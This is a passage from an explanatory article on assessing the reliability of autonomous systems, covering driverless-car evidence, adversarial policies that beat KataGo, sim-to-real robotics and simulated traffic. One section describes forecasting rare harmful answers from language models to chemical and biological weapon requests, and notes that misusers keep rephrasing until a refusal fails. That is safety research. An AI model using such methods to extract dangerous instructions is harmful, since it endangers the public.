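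Changing seasons raise a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter and will next drive through spring and summer in the same city. In the paper's example, difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. With that confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 failure-free summer ones.

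The benefit also levels off. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, 1,000 winter ones raise the assessor's confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 summer scenarios from 84% to 90%. More winter driving adds little because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe as winter. The example uses invented failure data, and the researchers leave software changes to future work.

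### Letting a small fleet earn a larger one

Companies often start with a few vehicles, wait to see whether anything goes wrong, and then add more. Bishop and colleagues (2022) call this confidence bootstrapping and work out when it is justified. They ask how likely the fleet is to avoid an accident over its next period of operation, which is an easier question than whether the accident rate is below some tiny number.

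Suppose an assessor has prior confidence P that the driving software has no dangerous faults. The fleet has completed some amount of driving without an accident and will now do k times as much again. If the software does have faults, let u be the chance that it would have survived the driving so far. The chance of an accident in the next period is then

(1 − P)(u − u^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)u)

The conservative method uses the value of u that makes this largest. Very dangerous software would probably have crashed already, and slightly faulty software will probably not crash soon, so the worst case lies between them. With P = 0.8 and k = 3, the chance of an accident is at most about 10%.

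In the paper's example, one test car drives 10,000 km in its first month without an accident. An assessor willing to accept a 10% chance of an accident can then allow three cars to drive for a month. If they have no accidents, nine cars can drive for the following month. At the end of that month, the fleet has completed 13 car-months, which is enough to let nine cars continue for another 4.3 months.

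A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster than a fixed one. If P is 0.92 and the assessor wants 95% confidence of no accident, k is 5, so a fixed fleet that has run for a year without an accident can run for five more. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of the time, so a year without an accident supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years.

Confidence bootstrapping limits the risk at each stage, but it does not show that the car is as safe as a human driver. Thirteen car-months amount to 130,000 km. By the rule of three, that record alone shows only that the car has less than one accident per 43,000 km, while human drivers average 800,000 km between police-reported crashes. The first month has no record behind it, so the decision to begin depends entirely on the prior confidence. The formula also assumes no accidents so far, so one accident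 would require a new assessment.

### What failure records leave out

A conservative method can still give an optimistic answer if the failure records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a car carry out its planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger, and some logs don't record which kind of failure occurred.

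If the monitor has never failed, it makes no difference whether the assessor distinguishes between types of failure. After one failure, it can matter a great deal. In one example, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing once. To regain the earlier level of confidence, an assessor who did not distinguish between the types would require roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one who did would require about 10 trillion.

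With weaker prior knowledge, no amount of further testing would be enough. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never raise a false alarm, then on the most sceptical reading, a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not good. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who does not know which types of failure occurred repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest result.

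Records can also mislead because successive miles are not independent. A car that makes a mistake in a snowstorm is more likely to make another in the next mile, and a long run without mistakes may only mean that the weather stayed fine. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the conservative method to allow for this. They found that failure-free testing can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence unless it was high enough before testing started, because, on the most sceptical reading, persistently easy conditions can explain a very long clean record better than a reliable system can. Miles driven by a thousand cars in varied places and weather are therefore better evidence than the same number of miles on one sunny route.

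### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Counting only failures ignores near misses. If two cars have driven the same distance without a crash, the formulas above give the same result for both, even if one nearly crashed every day. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, can make use of near misses. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

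*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to language models. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Each query therefore has a probability of producing a harmful answer, which researchers can measure even if the model refuses on the first attempt. A small test may contain only low-risk queries, but a model that answers billions will receive some much riskier ones.

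Let Q(n) be the risk that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, among the riskiest queries, Q(n) follows the rule

ln(−ln Q(n)) = A − B ln n

The researchers estimate A and B from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extend the line to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has a risk above 2 in a billion, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 45 in a million. Between these two points, −ln Q halves from 20 to 10. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, one query in 10,000 has a risk above 0.7%, and one in 100,000 has a risk above 8%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answers.

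Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, starting from 100 queries, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

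This is useful for deciding which dangers to investigate before release, but it is not precise enough to license a car, because a tenfold error could mean that a car judged as safe as human drivers has ten times as many fatal crashes. Measuring each query's risk by repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, although *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the amount with importance sampling, which produces harmful answers more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

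The forecasts could fail because they assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses. The line is also fitted to only ten queries, so chance can affect it considerably. The researchers checked the method only up to deployments a thousand times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes the line stays straight far beyond the range they checked.

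The rarest failures may also have a different cause from the near misses. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software can handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one, without the gradual build-up of stress that precedes many mechanical failures. Measuring the probability of a harmful answer partly avoids this problem, because the probability can rise before any harmful answer appears. A car might have no such warning sign. If its near misses all involved cyclists, extrapolating from them could fairly estimate how often it will hit a cyclist, but not how often it will fail to detect a white trailer across the road.

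## Experiments in Go, where the simulator is exact

A Go program practises in exactly the environment it will later play in, so differences between the two cannot explain its failures. Go can therefore test whether fast, exact simulation is enough to make a learned system reliable. Researchers have run this test on KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did and plays better than any human. They found that opponents too weak to beat an amateur could beat KataGo almost every time.

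### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attacking programs solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. In self-play both sides learn, but here only the attacker did. It could query KataGo's network on any position and see which moves the network ranked highest, but it could not inspect the network's parameters. During a game it could only place stones or pass. It began by playing randomly against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

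The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It tricked KataGo into ending the game by passing while some of the attacker's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules, KataGo got no points for that territory. After the researchers added a rule against passing too early, the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. By the rule of three, its chance of winning was then below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

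The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it won all 1,048 of its games. The board, the rules and KataGo's network were the same as in the 1,000-game test. That test was sound, but its result applied only to the opponent it used.

Understanding the weakness that the new attacker exploited takes a little knowledge of Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

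The attacker first builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. A human amateur would see that KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points left. But KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so the program plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last empty point and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture, so monitoring those estimates for near misses would have given almost no warning.

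Searching more lines of play before each move helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games to the attacker. When KataGo searched 4,096 lines per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When it searched 10 million lines, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a professional to beat almost anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

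### Three defences

In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to remove the weakness. They expected Go to be an easy case because the program was already superhuman, an attacker had few legal moves to choose from, and a person could explain to a novice how to avoid the trap.

The most direct defence is to train the system on the positions it misplays. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began doing this in December 2022, at first by starting 0.08% of training games from positions in the attack. KataGo soon beat the original attacker reliably. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved versions, and the new attackers also won most of their games, usually with a ring of a slightly different shape. In February 2024 Wu added positions from two of the new attacks to the training, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version.

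Their next defence was a nine-round contest. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had practised against in over 95% of games. But an attacker that had taken no part in the contest won 81% of games against the final version, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into that version. Most of that computing was KataGo's ordinary training, and the attacker used about 21% as much as the nine rounds alone.

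The contest did give KataGo some protection. The attacker won 81% of games when KataGo followed 512 lines of play per move, but only 4% when it followed 4,096. The hardening also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it had started from.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that it might therefore judge the safety of a group from local features, which would fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues also built a program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but the original attacker still won 2.5% of games against it with no further training, and 78% after further training.

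| Defence | Lines of play per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice on more attack positions (May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from outside the contest | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
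| Nine rounds, last attacker from the contest | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer program had little training. The attacker's additional training against it took about 73% as much computing as the program's own training, so this result shows that the weakness persists in a different design, but not that exploiting it takes little computing.

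Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may work better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two, and an attacking program's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. However, Tseng and colleagues describe an early version of this work as a test on positions from the original attack. All of the defences above did well against existing attacks, so the harder test would be to train an attacker against the new design.

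### KataGo in 2026

The attacks above date from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has improved since. Volunteers had contributed more than 95 million practice games by July 2026, according to KataGo's training page, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the project has released a transformer-based network. In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the added examples can't cover every unusual combination of features. These improvements mean that the win rates in the table may be too high for today's KataGo, but they give little reason to think that a new attacker would fail.

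KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (Guancha, 2026). Observers had thought that even one win would be a success. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. The researcher who used the ring trick, by contrast, beat an older KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

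### Why millions of games missed the weakness

In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program plays a finite number of games against an opponent that shares its habits. If neither side tends to build rings or attack them well, few training games include the capture of a ring, and training does little to correct the network's misjudgement of them. Tseng and colleagues think this is the most likely remaining cause, because changing the network design did not remove the weakness, but they do not rule out a more general limitation of deep learning.

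Wu explained in the interview that players have a rule of thumb for whether an enclosed point is a real eye. If the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it, the eye is usually false and will not keep the group alive. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Human players are sometimes fooled at first, but they can usually grasp the exception once someone explains it. KataGo's network seems to need many examples of each variation, and there are a great many. Wu listed some of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments: the size of the ring, the size of its eyes, whether the group inside is alive, and how many empty points each group has left.

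Another attack shows that a perfect simulator does not guarantee that a network learns every rule. Go forbids a player from recreating an earlier board position. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones where this rule then stopped it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo followed 512 lines of play. The simulator enforced the rule in every practice game, and KataGo's network even received a list of the moves the rule forbade. But Wu found that the network's predictions in the attack positions did not change when the rule did, and estimated that the exact form of the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of all positions.

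Unlimited practice therefore covers only the situations that arise in it. More games of the same kind improve the program's play in common positions but may barely improve it in rare ones. KataGo learned quickly when Wu changed what it practised. A famous Go problem from the early 1700s contains a huge group that looks ready to capture, but capturing it too early loses. Wu said ordinary Go programs are hopeless at this problem because such shapes almost never occur in normal games. After a week of training in which every game started from the problem, KataGo found plausible moves that Wu had not seen in earlier analyses.

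Self-play on simulated roads has the same limit, since even Apple's varied simulated drivers showed a learner only the behaviour that their rewards produced.

### Whether an attacker is a fair test

One objection is that hardly anyone uses a Go program this way. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Similarly, most drivers are not trying to find a manoeuvre that confuses a driverless car. If the dangerous situation almost never arises by itself, a program that fails in it can still be very reliable in use.

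The objection is right about average-case reliability, which depends on how often each situation occurs. Let p(s) be the share of games in which situation s arises and f(s) the probability that the program fails in it. The average failure rate is

Σ p(s) f(s)

and the worst case is the largest value of f(s), however rare s may be. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ring appears in one ordinary game in 100,000 and the program then loses 97% of the time. Rings would add about one loss per 100,000 games, and a tester who played 1,000 ordinary games would have a 99% chance of never meeting one. If the trick became popular and one opponent in ten used it, the program would lose nearly 10% of its games. The program would be the same, but p(s) would have risen 10,000-fold.

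Average performance is enough to justify trust when situations arise at stable rates, nobody gains by causing the dangerous ones, and people can tolerate an occasional failure. For example, a player who uses KataGo to review games can ignore the rare ring of stones it misjudges. The average is also the right measure of whether a fleet of cars reduces total crashes, if road conditions stay much the same.

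The worst case matters more when someone can choose the situation the system faces. People who want a language model to give dangerous instructions keep trying new requests until one works. A thief who discovers that a certain object makes a driverless lorry stop could use it repeatedly, on any vehicle running the same software. The worst case also matters more when a single failure would be catastrophic, as in an airliner or a nuclear plant, because good performance the rest of the time would not make up for it.

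Rare situations can also become common without an attacker, since a new road layout or an unusual winter can raise p(s) just as a popular trick does. The old Go problem is about three centuries old, so nobody designed it to defeat a computer. Searching for the worst case is useful even for a system with no attackers because it reveals failures before a change in conditions makes them frequent. The search does not measure how frequent those failures are now, so a 97% loss rate against an attacker does not estimate how often KataGo loses to ordinary players.

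### What the exact simulator made possible

Exact simulation made KataGo's weakness unusually easy to study, though it did not make KataGo reliable against new attackers. Over a thousand test games, the attacker's estimated win rate was 97.3%, plus or minus one percentage point. Because the simulated game is the real game, this figure needs no correction. Researchers could change one thing at a time, such as how far KataGo searched ahead, and repeat the test without risk of harming anyone. Whenever Wu altered the training, they could check within months whether the weakness had gone.

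In the nine-round contest, training the attackers to find new weaknesses took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to train varied attackers could let a program practise against enough of them to become robust. They also suggest that training methods that maintain a population of different players might find such weaknesses unaided. Engineers can search simulated traffic for failures in much the same way, but they must then check whether a real car would fail too.

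## Experiments that move robots from simulation to the real world

A robot's simulator, unlike a Go program's, is only approximately right, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on the real machine. Engineers have still used simulators to train a controller for the plasma in a fusion experiment and a drone that beat champion pilots. Other researchers have tested policies both in simulation and on real robots to find out how well the simulated results predict the real ones.

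### Sources of the simulation gap

Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. When a gripper closes on a cup, whether the cup slips depends on tiny differences in shape and friction that the simulator can only estimate. Real motors also respond slightly late, so a policy trained with instant responses may overcorrect and oscillate. Real sensors are noisy too. Camera images blur in fast turns, and position estimates drift. People and other robots are harder still to model, because no physical law predicts what they will do.

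*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the field, covers several remedies, of which two matter most here. Domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of the simulator. Let ξ stand for the uncertain settings, such as friction, mass and delay. Each practice run draws new settings from a range p(ξ), and training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward R over all of them:

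maximise E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Randomisation trains a policy in many versions of a simulation without identifying which one it is in, so the policy has to behave in a way that works in most of them. If reality resembles one of the versions, the policy should work there too. The drawback is caution, since a car that must be ready for ice will also brake early on dry asphalt. Randomisation also covers only the properties that the designers thought to vary.

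The alternative is to correct the simulator with real measurements. Engineers run the robot, record what it does, and compare each movement with what the simulator predicts from the same state s and command a. The difference is called the residual:

residual(s, a) = measured acceleration − simulated acceleration

Researchers fit a model to the differences between the simulator's predictions and the real robot's recorded behavior, add it to the simulator and continue training. This takes little data because the physics equations already predict most of the behavior. But the correction is only trustworthy near the states and commands in the recordings.

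### Racing a drone against champions

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, moved a racing drone from simulation to the real world by correcting the simulator. The drone, Swift, flew a 75-metre lap through seven square gates using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. Its software estimated its position, and a small neural network converted that estimate into thrust and rotation commands. The network was trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view and penalised it for crashing. Training ran for 100 million steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

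The researchers then recorded three flights of the real drone on the track, about 50 seconds in all, while external cameras measured its true position. The simulator's errors in predicting the drone's movement were largely repeatable, so the researchers corrected each prediction by the average error at the five most similar recorded moments. The errors in Swift's estimate of its own position were more random, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that could generate new errors of the same kind. Swift then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

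Three champion pilots practised on the track for a week and then raced Swift. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 in total. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, two came from being slower, four from colliding with the opponent and four from hitting a gate, so it lost about a third of its races to collisions. It took no account of its opponent and flew as fast as it could even when it was well ahead.

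Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether the correction was necessary. When they added realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors to a simple simulator, neither a policy trained without real data nor one trained with domain randomisation could finish a lap. Swift finished in every case. Giving the other methods the same model of sensor errors improved their results, but only Swift completed the track reliably. These tests favour Swift somewhat, because the sensor errors came from the model it was trained on.

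The correction was specific to one drone on one track. A change in lighting could make Swift's vision fail. Swift also had not learned to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could hit something at full speed and keep racing if the drone still flew.

### Holding a fusion plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network set the coil voltages 10,000 times a second. The training simulator calculated the plasma's shape from the balance between magnetic force and pressure, and the coil currents from circuit equations.

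The team used both remedies. They used recordings of TCV to measure the sensors' delay and noise and the power supplies' delay and offset, and built these into the simulator. They randomised only what they could not know before an experiment, such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance, and took the ranges from earlier experiments.

The researchers also trained the policy to avoid conditions that the simulator represented badly, by ending the run with a large penalty if the simulated plasma reached them. They handled a hardware fault in a similar way. The real power supplies sometimes stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so they penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to cross zero with a higher voltage.

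The network then controlled the real plasma without further training. Over most of a second, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 cm in shape, within the researchers' targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. In another experiment, it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. These results show that the simulator was accurate enough to train a precise controller. They do not give a failure rate, and Degrave and colleagues left quantifying the controller's robustness to future work.

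Later work aims to prevent dangerous plasma behaviour. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to an instability that can disrupt the plasma. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) studies how to shut the plasma down safely.

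Drone racing and plasma control are unusually well suited to this kind of training. Physicists know the main equations for both, and the engineers could measure most of what the equations left out. Each policy worked in one place, on hardware its designers knew in detail. Failure also did little harm, since a crashed drone can be repaired and losing the plasma in a research machine usually ends only that experiment. Hitting something on a third of flights would be unacceptable for a passenger aircraft. The opposing drone was the main thing Swift encountered that its equations didn't cover, and it caused as many of Swift's losses as the gates did.

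### Whether simulated tests predict real ones

Engineers can also use a simulator to test policies they trained elsewhere. To check whether such tests are informative, researchers run several policies in simulation and in reality, then correlate the two sets of scores. The usual measure, Pearson's r, is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of how well simulation predicts robots' real performance, and its results were rather discouraging. The researchers scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy and tested nine navigation policies in both, with 405 runs in each. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones under a minute. With the settings of a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all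 the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. On a score that also rewarded short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

Much of the discrepancy came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to exploit this to take shortcuts, but the real robot just stopped. After the researchers turned off sliding, the correlation for success rose to 0.844. That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the settings that gave the best match for the same nine policies in the same room. They also tried adding motor noise, but the simulator matched the real robot best without it. Real motors are noisy, so their model of the noise was probably wrong.

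A simulator has to match the test it replaces. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between results on real robots and results on a general set of simulated tasks, so methods that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. With simulations built to resemble the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

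Building a matching simulation by hand is slow, so many researchers now use learned video simulators. These networks take a camera image and a robot's next movements and generate video of what would happen. The policy receives this video and chooses its next movement, and the process repeats. Companies have built similar simulators for traffic.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared Google DeepMind's video simulator with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. The simulator ranked the policies accurately under familiar conditions. For one policy, it also predicted which changes would lower performance most, with a correlation of 0.86 between simulated and real success rates. Unfamiliar objects to pick up lowered performance the most, and toys left lying around the least. But the correlation rests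 on only a few kinds of change, and each episode lasted eight seconds.

Results from 2026 are stronger. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, generated 4,186 episodes of 30 seconds each with eight policies, and another AI model scored the videos. The average scores correlated at 0.989 with a public ranking based on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies in 90 matched sessions each. This test was easier because the simulator replayed a given sequence of movements, so the policies never had to respond to the generated video.

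These correlations show that video simulators can sort good policies from bad ones, but not that the predicted success rates are right. A simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's real success rate would still correlate perfectly with the real results. Choromanski and colleagues found that their simulator's success rates were too low. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, with five real runs for each policy and task, in which both simulators made the tasks too easy.

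Video simulators also tend to show failures as successes. If a gripper narrowly misses an object, the generated video may show the object rising with it. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this by comparing videos with a conventional physics simulator. According to its fitted line for a standard video model, a policy that actually succeeds 5% of the time would appear to succeed about 13% of the time. Further training that included the consequences of alternative actions reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. *ProWorld* (2026) reduced false successes by adding failed attempts to the training data, which suggests that the problem is partly a shortage of recorded failures.

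Errors also accumulate, because each generated frame becomes the starting point for the next. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 324,000 short video segments, joined into episodes of 20 to 30, and found that small mistakes in an early segment could change whether the task succeeded at the end. Looking realistic was also not enough to make a simulator accurate. Simulators with steadier backgrounds tended to predict outcomes less well, partly because a frozen picture has a perfectly steady background but doesn't show the effects of the robot's actions.

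High correlations may not carry over to new policies or new places. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error, as the wall-sliding robots did. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to show settings such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility, and the resulting scores still correlated at 0.970 with the real ranking. But that ranking came from ordinary rooms, so the result shows only that the edits barely changed the simulated ranking. It doesn't show that the ranking would hold in a real nuclear facility.

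### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still help to measure a real success rate, if engineers also measure the bias. Let Y be a policy's real score in some situation and F its score in a simulated copy of that situation. Averaged over all situations,

E[Y] = E[F] + E[Y − F]

This is true however bad the simulator is. Simulated runs are cheap, so N of them can estimate the first term precisely. The second term needs n paired runs, in which the robot attempts the same task in reality and in simulation. The combined estimate is

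(average of N simulated scores) + (average of n real-minus-simulated differences)

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to robot arms. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects, giving partial credit for a grasp. Over 60 objects, it averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulator underestimated its score by 0.058. On 700 further simulated objects, it averaged 0.174. Adding 0.058 to correct for the underestimate gives a combined estimate of 0.232 for its real score.

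The benefit is a smaller margin of error. If the two sets of runs are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

When N is large, the first term is close to zero. Real tests alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. For the tomato policy, Var(Y) was 0.104 and Var(Y − F) was 0.054. Adding simulation lowers the standard error from √(0.104/60) = 0.042 to about 0.031. With unlimited simulation, each paired run would be as informative as 0.104/0.054 = 1.9 real runs without a simulated counterpart.

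The same calculation gives very different results for the other experiments by Badithela and colleagues. The experiment in the last row used a second simulator with different lighting in place of the real world.

| Test | Correlation between paired scores | Var(Y) | Var(Y − F) | Real runs that one paired run can replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 1.9 |
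| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 1.5 |
| General-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.5 |
| One simulator predicting another | 0.97 | 0.116 | 0.006 | 19 |

With the three easier positions, adding the simulator makes the estimate worse, because the simulated scores are unrelated to the real ones and only add noise. Engineers can limit this damage by giving the simulated scores less weight. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the variance is

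Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/n

where ρ is the correlation between paired scores. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, but one of 0.05 reduces it by only a quarter of a percent. Engineers also have to estimate the best weight from the same few real runs, which can make them overconfident.

Badithela and colleagues saved a little over 25% of real tests with the tomato policy and over 20% with the general-purpose policy in four positions. These savings are smaller than you would expect from the table because they used strict confidence intervals, which remain valid for small samples and however the scores are distributed. A real score lies between 0 and 1, but the difference between two scores can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a strict method has to allow for more extreme values.

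Even a strict interval assumes that the paired and simulated situations are of the same kind. Here the extra simulated objects came from a digital library, while the real ones were mostly toy kitchen items. If the library's objects were harder to grasp, the combined estimate would be too low, and the paired runs would not reveal the difference. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same statistical method with detailed 3D reconstructions of the test scenes.

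The correlations in the table compare individual runs of one policy, whereas the figures near 0.99 for video simulators compare the averages of different policies. A simulator could rank eight policies perfectly but predict poorly which objects one of them will drop. Its ranking would then do little to reduce the number of real tests needed.

### Rare failures

The combined method works much better for common failures than for rare ones. In the three easier positions, the robot averaged 0.983 out of 1, so it had few failures, and the simulator did not predict them. A system safe enough to release would fail far less often than this.

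A simple bound shows how much the real tests limit the claim. Every real failure either also happens in the simulated copy or does not, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure, simulated success)

Simulated runs can measure very precisely how often the robot fails in simulation, but only paired runs can measure how often the real robot fails and the simulation succeeds. Suppose 60 paired runs include no such case. By the rule of three, such cases could still occur in up to 5% of runs, and a billion successful simulated runs would not lower that figure. To show by this method that a robot fails less than once in a million runs, engineers would need about three million paired runs, as many as if they had no simulator. They would need fewer only if they had another reason to believe that the simulator misses very few failures.

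Simulation is more useful for finding rare failures than for estimating how often they happen. Choromanski and colleagues edited images to add hazards that would be dangerous to set up with a real robot. In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand, and in another, a robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers recreated both scenes with real props, the robot made the same mistakes. Two confirmed cases can't establish how common such mistakes would be in a home, but they gave the engineers specific faults to fix before anyone was hurt.

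## Simulated traffic as evidence about real driving

A car shares the road with people who respond to it, whereas a robot arm in a test kitchen works among objects that mostly stay where they are. If the car edges forward at a junction, another driver may brake, wave it through or speed up to get ahead, and a simulator has to predict which. The simulator also has to produce crashes about as often as they happen on real roads, although recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any. If the test includes the car's perception software, the simulated signals from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) must be realistic enough that the software reacts as it would to real ones.

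The simplest simulators replay a recorded drive. The other vehicles cannot react, as in the BC-SAC tests, so one may hit the tested car if it leaves the original driver's path. In a reactive traffic model, a program controls each of the other road users, so they brake or swerve when the tested car gets in their way. Most such models supply only positions and speeds, but a learned world model generates the sensor signals. For example, *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a network that takes the car's planned path, a map and boxes marking other road users, and generates matching video for seven cameras as well as lidar data.

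Reactive simulators make test results harder to compare. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that what happens in an interactive scenario depends on the car under test. A cautious car and a bold one that start from the same junction will encounter different events.

### Making crashes frequent without changing the answer

A reactive simulator can in principle measure a crash rate directly, but human drivers crash so rarely that this takes an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimated crash rate for that change.

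Let x stand for everything the other road users do in one simulated drive, and p(x) for its probability in ordinary traffic. Let c(x) be 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 if it does not. The probability of a crash is

P = Σ p(x) c(x)

Now suppose engineers alter the traffic so that x has probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

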